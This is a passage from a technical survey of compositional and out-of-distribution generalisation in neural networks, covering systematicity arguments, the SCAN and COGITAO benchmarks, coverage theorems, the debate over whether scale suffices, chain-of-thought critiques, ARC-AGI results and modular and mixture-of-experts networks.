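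A *classical* theory, in which the mind manipulates symbols, explains systematicity by holding that the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions and that one set of rules builds both. In a simple network, one unit might stand for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", with no parts in common. An engineer could build a network with both units, but could just as easily build one with only the first. So even if some networks are systematic, connectionism does not explain why minds always are. A connectionist could add structured symbols and rules for combining them, but the network would then implement a classical theory. *Systematicity redux* restates the argument as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or is not an alternative to the classical theory.

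Some critics, according to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, denied that the regularities were genuine. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise that connectionists do without structured representations, since connectionists had made numerous attempts to build them. Paul Smolensky proposed a structured representation that he regarded as non-classical. To represent "John loves Mary", it multiplies a vector for "John" by a vector for "the one who loves", does the same for "Mary" and "the one who is loved", and adds the results. Later steps can work on the sum without first recovering the symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other models offered as answers, and comments that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

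Another reply is that symbols and rules do not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a symbolic grammar that generates "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The classical theorist must add that the mind's rules are general, and a connectionist could make a similar assumption about how networks learn. This seems the strongest reply because it puts the two theories in the same position.

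Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human minds are necessarily systematic, so a network that recombines parts well would not refute them. Someone who wants to use a network cares more about whether training produces this ability, and under what conditions.

### SCAN and meta-learning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested compositional generalisation in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their benchmark, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which were then standard for translation, and varied how they divided the commands between training and test.

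With a random split, accuracy was 99.8%. When the training commands took up to 22 actions and the test commands took 24 to 48, the best network got about 21% right. In a third split, training included "jump" only by itself but the other verbs in all their combinations, and the best network scored about 1% on commands such as "jump twice".

The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave about 90% accuracy. The command "turn left" appeared only on its own in training, but the networks had been trained to produce the action in many contexts, because it also occurs in the outputs for "walk left" and many other commands. This suggests that generalisation depends on the contexts in which a part occurs as well as on whether it occurs.

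Five years later, Lake and Baroni got much better results from a transformer by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), each training episode had its own small language, with a few example phrases and their outputs, followed by new phrases to interpret. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network had to infer them from the examples in its input instead of memorising them, a form of in-context learning. On a test with invented words, people gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On SCAN, a version of the method had an error rate of at most 0.22% on three splits that test systematicity, including the one with "jump", but it got every item wrong on the split with longer outputs.

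Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue that such a network may simply learn the distribution its tasks come from, which would require no compositionality. Lehman and colleagues made a similar point about training on a distribution of tasks. The network's complete failure on longer outputs fits this criticism. It did, however, recombine words whose meanings it had just learned, which is a real ability even if it extends only to languages like those in training.

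Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also show how a good score can come from a built-in bias. In their task, a network receives a picture of a coloured shape and must draw the result of moving it left or up. Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, four of which appear in training. The hardest of the other four differs from every training combination in at least two factors. An ordinary transformer, a convolutional network and a simpler network never drew it correctly. A network designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels was right every time. When the actions were rotations instead, copying rows and columns no longer helped, and this network did not generalise to the hardest combination either.

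### What training must cover

SCAN's "jump" split satisfies the definition's second condition, since every word in the test also occurs in training. That condition is therefore not enough to ensure success. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about what else training should contain. They treat a written chain of reasoning as the result of many hidden choices. Some select a *skill*, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select a *routing mechanism*, which determines which earlier result the next step uses.

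The theorem concerns the places where these choices must fit together, and a new problem may require one choice to fit several others at once. A *local witness* for such a place is a training problem in which the same choices fit together in the same way. If every such place in the new problem has a local witness, the pieces that the model learned separately can fit together without contradiction, even though the whole combination is new.

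Suppose a program edits text one step at a time, and each step interacts only with the one before it. Training includes "sort, then reverse" and "reverse, then delete the vowels", which together cover both pairs of adjacent steps in the new program "sort, reverse, delete the vowels". Training does not cover "delete the vowels, then sort", although it includes both operations. That program can also create a situation absent from training, because a word made entirely of vowels leaves nothing to sort.

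Under this simplification, 24 skills form 24² = 576 ordered pairs but about 110 billion possible eight-step programs. Training can practically cover all the pairs, but not all the programs. As with the lamb and the sorbet, it has to cover the interactions. If a step depended on the two steps before it, training would have to cover 13,824 triples.

The proof is short and works layer by layer through the choices that the new problem requires. At each point, the condition guarantees a training problem in which that group of choices occurred together, so no step needs an unfamiliar combination. The difficulty is in the assumptions. The model must have learned the separate choices correctly, and a second theorem, on when those choices can be identified from the training data, needs a long list of conditions that nobody has verified for ordinary text. The first theorem also doesn't establish whether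 training will find the correct solution.

Kong and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1-8B, using 24 text-editing functions and ten routing mechanisms. The prompts named the functions but did not define them. The model first learned from written solutions to three-step problems. It then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. On unseen four-step problems, accuracy depended heavily on the material used in the second stage:

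| Second stage | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Isolated functions | 14.8% |
| Three-step problems | 42.6% |

Another experiment removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage and then put them back in different forms. Adding them back in isolation recovered only part of the lost accuracy and did little for deeper combinations. Adding problems that combined them with other functions recovered much more. This fits the theorem, because practice with an isolated function provides no witness for how it combines with another. But the experiment did not measure witnesses directly, and multi-step problems also give more practice in tracking intermediate results.

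Kong and colleagues explain the role of reinforcement learning with a formula. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts at a problem contains some useful step, and that these attempts succeed more often than the rest by a margin Δ. If R is the overall success rate, the step's share among successful attempts exceeds p by

p(1 − p)Δ / R.

For example, suppose 10% of attempts contain the step and succeed 50% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. Then R is 23%, and about 22% of successful attempts contain the step, so rewarding success makes the step more common. If p is zero, the gain is also zero, so reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a combination that the model never tries.

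Tests on familiar problems can miss gaps in coverage. When the written solutions omitted four functions that the reinforcement learning stage included, final accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on familiar three-step combinations, but from 55% to 36% on unseen ones.

### New combinations that compute old functions

A new combination of operations can also define a task the model has already learned. Sorting the letters of a word and then taking the most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting, because a single letter is already sorted. A model trained on the first program can therefore solve the second without recombining the operations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this *composition equivalence* and argue that it has inflated many earlier results.

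In one study, small transformers were trained on sequences of two to six operations and tested on sequences absent from training. In one dataset, each operation replaced every letter according to its own random table, and no two sequences computed the same function. Models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length. When a "do nothing" operation was added, which creates many equivalent sequences, they scored close to 100% on sequences with the same number of active operations.

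In a second dataset, with operations such as sorting and keeping only the vowels, Pruthi and colleagues controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. The 4% figure came from a strict criterion, which counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs. When the criterion required a match on 95% of inputs, accuracy on test sequences with no equivalent in training was 84%, because partial equivalents remained in the training data.

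Models that also learned to write out the intermediate results did far better, staying close to perfect on both datasets when training and test sequences had the same length. Writing out each result turns one unfamiliar function into a series of familiar ones. Adding layers did not have the same effect in these tests, since transformers with 12 layers showed similar trends to those with 3.

Even the step-by-step models depended on *module coverage*, the extent to which each operation appears in the same positions and with the same neighbours in training and test. Pruthi and colleagues measured differences in position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. If a position holds operation A in 90% of training sequences and B in the rest, and these shares are reversed in the test, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.8. It becomes infinite if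 an operation appears in a position in the test where it never appeared in training. Accuracy fell for both kinds of model as the divergence grew.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, though a user who needs the right answer may not care whether the model recombined anything. The rule is harder to apply outside artificial tasks. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the outputs of real programs. Accuracy on the test functions rose substantially when the training set included other implementations of them, but improved little on functions left out entirely. Real programs differ in many ways at once, however, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that functional equivalence was the only cause of the improvement.

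### Unseen values of one factor

None of these coverage conditions helps with a value that never occurred in training. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested both such values and new combinations of familiar ones, using 17 learning methods and more than 2,000 trained vision models. Each picture had known factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, and the model had to recover all of them. The pictures ranged from simple drawn shapes to photographs of objects on a robotic finger.

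About 30% of the pictures were available for training, chosen so that the test contained new combinations of familiar values, values between familiar ones, or values beyond the training range. Most models did much worse on all three tests than after a random split, with the largest drops on the photographs. On one set of computer-generated scenes, they did fairly well on new combinations and intermediate values, but still failed beyond the training range.

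To see where the errors came from, Schott and colleagues then moved a single factor outside its training range. The models usually still recovered the other factors correctly. For example, a model shown an object larger than any in its training data could misjudge the object's size but get its position right.

The errors on that factor also followed a pattern: nearly all predictions were closer to the average of the training values than the true value was. For example, if the training sizes averaged 2, a model shown an object of size 5 might predict 2.6, which is only a fifth as far from the average as the true size. On three of the four datasets, different architectures made similar errors.

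This is compatible with the finding that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data. That finding concerns inputs whose values grow without limit, whereas a picture of a larger object has the same range of pixel values as any other picture. A new value of a factor, such as a larger size, therefore need not put the input far from the training data.

Schott and colleagues also gave a small network the true factors as separate inputs, changed only in order and sign. It generalised almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99), so the difficulty lay in extracting the factors from the pixels. Several of the 17 methods were designed to learn separate factors, but on the shifted tests they did worse overall than ordinary supervised training.

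## Whether larger models and broader data are enough

If methods designed to separate factors do worse than ordinary training, scaling up ordinary training may be the better approach. This view is the main alternative to every proposal for a new kind of representation. Its supporters expect that a large standard network trained on broad enough data will not need modules, causal models or external stores. The main evidence for this view is the success of large language models. Uselis and colleagues describe reliance on scale as the dominant approach in machine learning.

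### Two ways to reduce the same error

The view that larger models and broader data are enough combines two claims that need different evidence. The coverage claim is that broad training data include nearly everything users ask for, so little remains out of distribution. The generalisation claim is that large models also answer correctly in cases their training data did not cover.

Suppose 20% of the requests a model receives are unfamiliar, meaning unlike those in its training data, and the model errs on 60% of these and 2% of the rest. Its overall error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%. If the developers broaden the training data until only 2% of requests are unfamiliar, the overall error falls to about 3.2%. If they instead keep the same coverage and reduce the error on unfamiliar requests to 15%, the overall error falls to 4.6%.

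These two improved models have similar scores, but their errors will differ if users start asking for new things. If 20% of requests to either model are unfamiliar, the model with broader data goes back to an error of 13.6%, while the model that generalises better stays at 4.6%. A company cannot tell which kind of model it has from the overall error on past requests.

Coverage also has a practical limit, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than anyone can collect data. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, there are about half a billion ways to give one noun two adjectives, more than the number of images in the dataset. Even with the broadest data, a model therefore has to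 generalize to most combinations from examples of others.

### A standard network that learned the parts

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether an ordinary network can do this. They built families of artificial tasks from M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights, Θₖ. A task selects up to K modules, gives each a strength zₖ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. The correct output for an input x is

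y = Ω · max(0, Σ zₖΘₖx),

where the sum runs over the selected modules and Ω is a matrix that all the tasks share. With 16 modules taken three at a time there are 560 possible selections, and with 32 taken six at a time there are 906,192.

The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. It received x and a description of the task, and nothing in its architecture corresponded to the modules. Redhardt and colleagues withheld some tasks from training and measured how well the network's outputs on them matched the correct ones.

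Redhardt and colleagues found that performance on the withheld tasks improved as they added modules, combined more of them in each task, or withheld a smaller share of tasks. The number of training tasks needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger networks did consistently better, even though they can memorise more. How the task was described made little difference as long as the network was large enough. The researchers tried six kinds of description, including plain-language instructions and worked examples, and R² on withheld tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six.

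They also proved a theorem that may explain why size helps. A network that stores every task separately needs exponentially more capacity as tasks combine more modules. For a given accuracy, another network can compute every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules combined three at a time to 32 combined six at a time multiplies the number of possible combinations by about 1,600, but only about doubles the size of this second network. If training tends to produce the simpler of two solutions, it should tend to produce the general one when there are many modules and may lead to memorisation when there are few. The theorem shows that the general solution exists, but whether training is guaranteed to produce it remains an open question.

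The networks that generalised had also separated the tasks into parts, without anyone designing them to. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of a network's activations, to recover the strengths zₖ on withheld tasks. When the task description consisted of worked examples, a linear decoder applied to the description did worse than always guessing the average, while one applied to the network's third layer reached an R² of 0.90. The parts were harder to decode from the activations of networks that generalised poorly, even if the input had listed the modules directly.

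Four image generators showed a weaker version of this link. They were given prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt", and another model judged the pictures. Success varied across types of prompt, and how well a linear decoder could recover the parts of a prompt accounted for between 49% and 76% of that variation. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the generators use the decoded information.

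All of this depends on what the training tasks cover. The networks failed when a module was missing from training, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones caused a noticeable drop in performance, perhaps because a network can easily memorise the handful of tasks in which a rare module appears. Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage only because they wrote the tasks themselves. They leave open how to find a good enough training distribution for real data, where the underlying parts are mostly unknown.

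### More data of the same kind

Uselis and colleagues, whose theory of additive activations describes the best case, found much worse results in practice. They trained ResNet-50 image networks to name two factors in each picture. With three values per factor, training included six of the nine possible combinations. Accuracy was near 100% on those six and dropped by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy in naming the digit dropped by about 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one factor dropped by only 3 to 17%. These results are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

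Training on four times as many pictures still left drops of 60 to 80%. In that experiment, each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other, as if all the squares were red, all the circles blue and all the triangles green, so one factor perfectly predicted the other. The result shows that more data cannot make up for a lack of variety, but few supporters of scale would claim that it can when two factors are perfectly confounded.

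Uselis and colleagues found that more varied training data improved accuracy on unseen combinations, both when they increased the number of values per factor and when they included more combinations of the same values. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the diversity of the training data matters, along with their quantity and the architecture.

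Broad pretraining also helped. Uselis and colleagues used two combinations per value to train simple classifiers on the activations of networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which had already been trained on very large image collections. The best network exceeded 90% accuracy on some factors in every dataset but was much less accurate on others. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. All the pretrained networks beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all of them still improved when the classifiers' training data included more combinations. So pretraining had supplied only part of the structure that the theory needs.

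### No gain from 1 to 25 million parameters

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of puzzles in which a model must apply a named sequence of operations to coloured objects on a grid. There are 28 operations, such as moving an object up, rotating it or cropping its edge. In one group of experiments, models were trained on three operations, singly and in pairs, except for one pair kept for the test. Four types of transformer, each with about a million parameters, got between 16.5% and 81% of grids right on the sequences used in training, and at most 0.1% on the unseen pair.

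Increasing the size of two looped transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also trained another of the transformers on ten times as many examples for one set of operations, and this did not help either. Their score is strict, since it counts a grid as correct only if every cell is, but the errors were systematic. With a million examples, 73% of the outputs for the unseen pair were exactly what one of the practised sequences would have produced, because the model had applied that sequence instead of the one in its instructions.

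This seems to contradict Redhardt and colleagues' findings. Network size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two studies used networks of overlapping sizes. The number of parts is a better explanation. Three operations form only nine ordered pairs, so a network needs little capacity to memorise the practised ones and can fit the training data without finding a general solution. The studies also expanded their data differently, with COGITAO adding more grids for the same sequences and Redhardt and colleagues adding new combinations.

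The tasks also differ in whether order matters. Adding matrices gives the same result in any order, but rotating and then cropping an object can give a different result from cropping and then rotating it. The second operation has to work on whatever the first one produced, and training never included that combination for the withheld pair. According to coverage theorems, this kind of gap can cause failures. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used only operations that move an object, one of their transformers got between 30% and 51% of unseen pairs right.

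These differences make the two results compatible, but nobody has shown which difference matters most. COGITAO's generator could be used to test this, because its 28 operations form 784 ordered pairs. Training models on several hundred pairs and testing them on the rest would show whether they still fail when there are many parts. If they did, Redhardt and colleagues' result would apply to a much narrower class of tasks than their paper's title suggests.

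### The dispute over chain of thought

Supporters of scale can object that all these networks had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Writing out these steps greatly improved results in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. *Substitute* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so CODE becomes PBQR. *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so CODE becomes ODEC. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the final one.

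On sequences from training, the models were right every time. On a new sequence of familiar operations, the whole chain was right 0.01% of the time. The separate scores for the intermediate string and the answer explain more than this total:

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
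| All except substitute–substitute | Substitute–substitute | 100% | 0.01% |
| Substitute–shift only | Shift–substitute | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training sequence that began with a shift continued with a substitution. A model that learned "after a shift, substitute" would make no errors in training and would fail the test in the same way, getting the first step right and the second wrong. With only two operations, the training data contain nothing that would discourage this shortcut.

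In the last row, the models wrote the steps in the wrong order and still got every answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. This is a case of what Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. These responses all fail under the headline score, which requires the whole chain to be correct. The result supports one of Zhao and colleagues' warnings, that a written chain need not show how to do the requested task, even when the answer is right.

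In other tests, the sequence included an operation that was absent from training, and the models scored 0%. Those results are weak evidence about reasoning, since no learner could know what an unfamiliar operation does from its name alone.

Changes of length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Adding a meaningless token to the question also reduced accuracy. But accuracy on new sequences rose quickly when further training included a very small share of the unseen sequence, about 0.015%. The model may have already learned the operations and needed only examples of how to combine them, though it may instead have learned one more pattern.

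Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a bound on the error under a new distribution,

test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the largest possible loss, TV the total variation distance, n the number of training examples and δ the permitted chance of failure. Like other bounds of this kind, it sets only an upper limit, so it does not show that performance must get worse as the distance grows. When TV is 1, the right side is at least twice the worst possible loss, which a perfect model and a useless one both satisfy. The last term also leaves out the size of the hypothesis class, so it is valid only for a model fixed before anyone draws the training sample. The case against chain of thought therefore rests on the experiments.

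In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke makes three objections to the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The first is that the model he describes, with about 600,000 parameters, is too small to reveal anything about reasoning. The current version of the study largely answers this objection, because models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters failed in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues also found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on data they had checked was new to those models. But all these models learned the task from a very narrow set of sequences. The experiments show that a larger model does not make up for narrow training, and they do not test broad training.

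Goedecke's other objections concern what counts as reasoning. He points out that applying two fixed operations is computation, because the model doesn't choose an approach or have occasion to notice a mistake and try something else, as reasoning models routinely do. This is his best point, because a model that can check its work has a way to recover from an unfamiliar step, and the letter task gives it no reason to do so.

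He also objects that the study compares models with an ideal reasoner that doesn't exist, since people too rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. Madan similarly reports surprising limits to human generalisation. This is a fair objection to the word "mirage". It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model will fail on a new kind of request, because the failure does the same harm whether or not a person would have failed too.

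### Problems that need longer solutions

More varied data would fix the gaps in the letter task. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) describe a kind of shift that they believe no amount of data can fix. They define *complexity out-of-distribution* generalisation as success on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training problem. They base this on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute this in general, so they suggest substitutes such as the number of reasoning steps.

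For example, a model might learn to multiply single digits by recalling the answers, but recall would not be enough for 47 × 89, which takes several smaller multiplications and additions that the model has to organise. A longer input is not necessarily more complex in this sense. A long row of identical letters can be trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle may take many steps.

Samiei and colleagues argue that scaling data cannot solve the problem, because someone can always think of a test problem more complex than any in the training set. This shows that no training set can cover every problem, but not that a model trained on enough data will fail on more complex ones, because it may have learned a procedure that works at any length. They conclude that generalising to more complex problems needs a suitable inductive bias, but a standard architecture could provide that bias if it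 can write out as many steps as a problem requires. Real systems also don't have to solve problems of unlimited complexity, because users have limited time and computers have limited memory.

Longer solutions give errors more chances to accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step solution is fully correct only 37% of the time. If the model finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, this rises to about 90%. Checking intermediate results can therefore matter more than a small gain in the accuracy of each step. Tests that don't allow checking will underestimate a system that can check its work.

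### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which began with Chollet's 2019 puzzles, test the most capable models on problems intended to be new to them. In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver must infer a rule from a few example pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. Early progress came partly from methods that do more than run a trained network once, such as writing candidate programs or training further on each puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by July 2026.

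ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is, then reach it. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of games won. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all of the games, while the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

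In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that passes a game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input during a long game. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports both scores. The foundation uses the Standard result to compare models, so the rise over six months is from 0.50% to 62.7%.

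The rise is strong evidence that systems built on large neural networks can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that larger models and broader data are enough. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses comes from software outside the model, so part of the ability depends on how the system manages information during a game. Better training for long reasoning may also have contributed, and the scores alone do not show how much of the rise is due to these factors rather than to model size and data.

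### When the training data are secret

It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. The scored games are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their solutions, but a developer could still train on the published games and thousands of similar ones. The scored games would then be new draws from a familiar distribution, a point Lehman and colleagues make about sampling tasks. A model trained this way could get the same score as one that had learned a general method for exploring unknown games. Knowing the training data could help distinguish these two explanations for a score, but developers of leading models rarely disclose it in enough detail.

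Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues faced this problem when they tested leading models of the time on their grid puzzles. Each prompt contained five examples, followed by a grid to transform. When given the names of the operations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 puzzles whose sequence appeared in the examples and 14 of 50 with an unseen combination. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4, respectively. "Unseen" here means absent from the examples in the prompt, since nobody outside the companies knows which sequences were in the training data.

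Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that scaling up models does not solve their puzzles. But the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini solved only 1 of 50 and 0 of 50 in the same two conditions, so the more capable models did better on both kinds of puzzle. Each model had only one attempt per prompt, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The tested models did worse on unseen combinations, but this doesn't show whether later models will too.

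Long reasoning makes it even harder to judge whether a task is out of distribution, because the answer depends on whether we examine the whole task, its steps or individual tokens. An unfamiliar game may consist of familiar steps, such as trying an action, comparing two screens and revising a guess. A model can then succeed at a game unlike any in its training data while writing each token in a familiar kind of context. This would be useful generalisation, but it depends on the steps remaining familiar, and final scores do not show when they no longer are.

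Outside researchers can partly test whether a model generalizes beyond its training data. If they use problems written after its training ended, the model cannot have copied the answers, but the problems may still closely resemble ones it was trained on. Researchers can also fine-tune an open model on material it demonstrably does not know, as Zhao and colleagues did, which controls what it learns about that material but not what it learned before. A more direct test would be to train a large model on data that omits chosen combinations but includes all their parts in other combinations, then measure its accuracy on the omitted ones. Repeating this at several model sizes, and with more or less varied data, would separate the benefit of broader coverage from the ability to generalize beyond it. Only the developers of the leading models can run this test on them, because only they have the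 training data.

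## Modular neural networks

Goyal and Bengio think larger datasets and more computing power matter but are insufficient without further inductive biases. They think a model should divide its knowledge into small, fairly independent pieces and recombine them to suit each situation. A neural network can do this with *modules*, parts that have their own parameters and can be used or replaced individually and combined in new ways.

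Goyal and Bengio propose six biases:

- High-level variables, such as objects and their attributes, play causal roles.
- A change in distribution comes from an intervention that affects only a few of these variables.
- Knowledge is generic, so one rule applies to many instances.
- Dependencies are sparse, meaning that each rule involves only a few variables.
- The causal chains used for learning and explanation are short, even if the events in them are far apart in time.
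- Processing depends on context, combining goals and expectations with incoming signals.

Modular networks mainly build in two inductive biases, generic knowledge and sparse dependencies. Goyal and Bengio expect even good inductive biases to help less when the dataset is very large, so they suggest testing them on new distributions with only a few examples. They leave open how to combine all six biases they discuss in one system.

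### Routers and modules

Many modular networks compute

y = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x).

Each fᵢ is a module, usually a small neural network, and the *router* g sets the weight of each module's output. If three modules output 10, 20 and 60 and their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the network outputs 13. *Soft* routing can give every module some weight, while *hard* routing uses only one or a few modules, so the network can skip computing the rest.

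The modules and the router have to be learned together, because the router cannot learn which module suits an input until the modules differ, and the modules come to differ only if the router routes inputs to them differently. The router is also a learned function, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs and may choose the wrong modules for a new task even when the network contains the right ones.

*Neural module networks*, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoid part of this problem by taking the routing from the question. For "What colour is the vase?", a language parser produces the layout "find the vase, then describe its colour". One module marks where the vase is in the picture. The next takes the picture and the marked region and outputs "blue". Here the modules form a chain, and the layout gives one module all the weight at each step. A network that has learned to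 find dogs from other questions can then name a dog's colour without being trained on that question.

This works when the wording of a question reveals the steps needed to answer it. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) notes that optimisation becomes harder when the learner has to discover the layout itself. One method it describes uses reinforcement learning to choose the modules for each example.

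*Recurrent independent mechanisms*, which Goyal, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2019, have no parser. They process a sequence such as a video, and each module keeps its own internal state from one time step to the next. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every module uses its state to divide its attention between the current input and a blank input made of zeros.
2. The modules that pay least attention to the blank become active. Only a fixed number can do so, for example three out of six, so the modules compete.
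3. Each active module updates its state with its own weights, using what it read from the input. The others keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, including inactive ones, and adjust their own.

In a video of two bouncing balls, each ball could have its own module, and the modules would need to exchange information only when the balls collide. But the design doesn't guarantee this division, because training rewards only good predictions. *Compositional Attention* (2021) explains that many modular systems are recurrent because their designers want to reuse each module in many situations. It also reports that limiting communication between modules often improves performance and speeds up adaptation.

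### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many current language models contain another kind of module. A standard transformer layer passes every token through the same feed-forward network, while a *mixture-of-experts* layer has many such networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. The idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues adapted it to very large language models in 2017.

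For each token, the router multiplies the token's activations by a weight matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the highest scores, perhaps two, and converts them into weights that sum to 1. The layer then runs only the selected experts and adds their weighted outputs.

A layer with 64 experts of 100 million parameters each has 6.4 billion expert parameters, but each token uses only 200 million of them. The model can therefore store much more than a standard network that does the same amount of arithmetic per token, although all the experts still take up memory. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) also says that modularity makes large models more efficient to train and run.

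This saving depends on how many experts process each token, so a router that assigned tokens by an arbitrary fixed rule, using the same number of experts, would save just as much. Training for accurate prediction may lead experts to specialise, but it does not require any expert to cover a subject that a person would recognise.

Developers also commonly train the router to use the experts about equally. Otherwise, if the router happens to choose one expert often at first, that expert gets more training and improves, so the router chooses it even more often. But equal use can conflict with a meaningful division of the text, such as one by subject. Suppose a layer has eight experts and sends each token to one of them, and each expert handles 12.5% of the tokens. If 40% of the training text is computer code, at least four experts must process code, and a subject that makes up 1% of the text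 must share an expert with other subjects.

### Do modules learn the true rules?

To find out whether training produces meaningful modules, researchers need tasks whose true parts they know. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created such tasks from between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names a rule. The correct output is

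y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. Under one rule the answer might be 2x₁ − x₂, and under another x₁ + 3x₂.

They also designed rules for two other kinds of network. For attention networks, each rule determined which two items in a sequence to look up, what to retrieve from them and how to combine the results. For recurrent networks, each rule determined how to update a running state at each step. Every task had two versions, one where the answer was a number and one where it was only the number's sign.

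Mittal and colleagues compared four models with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The modular ones had exactly as many modules as there were rules.

| Model | How it selects modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has no separate modules |
| Modular | Each module computes its own weight from the whole input, including the rule label |
| Modular-op | A router sets the weights from the rule label alone |
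| GT-Modular | The rule label directly selects the matching module |

GT stands for "ground truth". In an ordinary application nobody could build this model, because nobody knows the true rules.

Two measures detect *collapse*, in which the network neglects some of its modules. Suppose there are four equally common rules and four modules. Modules 1 and 2 each handle one rule, module 4 handles two, and module 3 is never active. If p(m) is module m's share of the total activity and R is the number of rules, the worst-case measure is

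1 − R · min p(m).

Here it equals 1, the worst possible score, because one module does nothing. The average measure adds up how far the underused modules fall below an equal share, then scales the total to between 0 and 1. In this example it is 0.25 × 4/3, or about 0.33.

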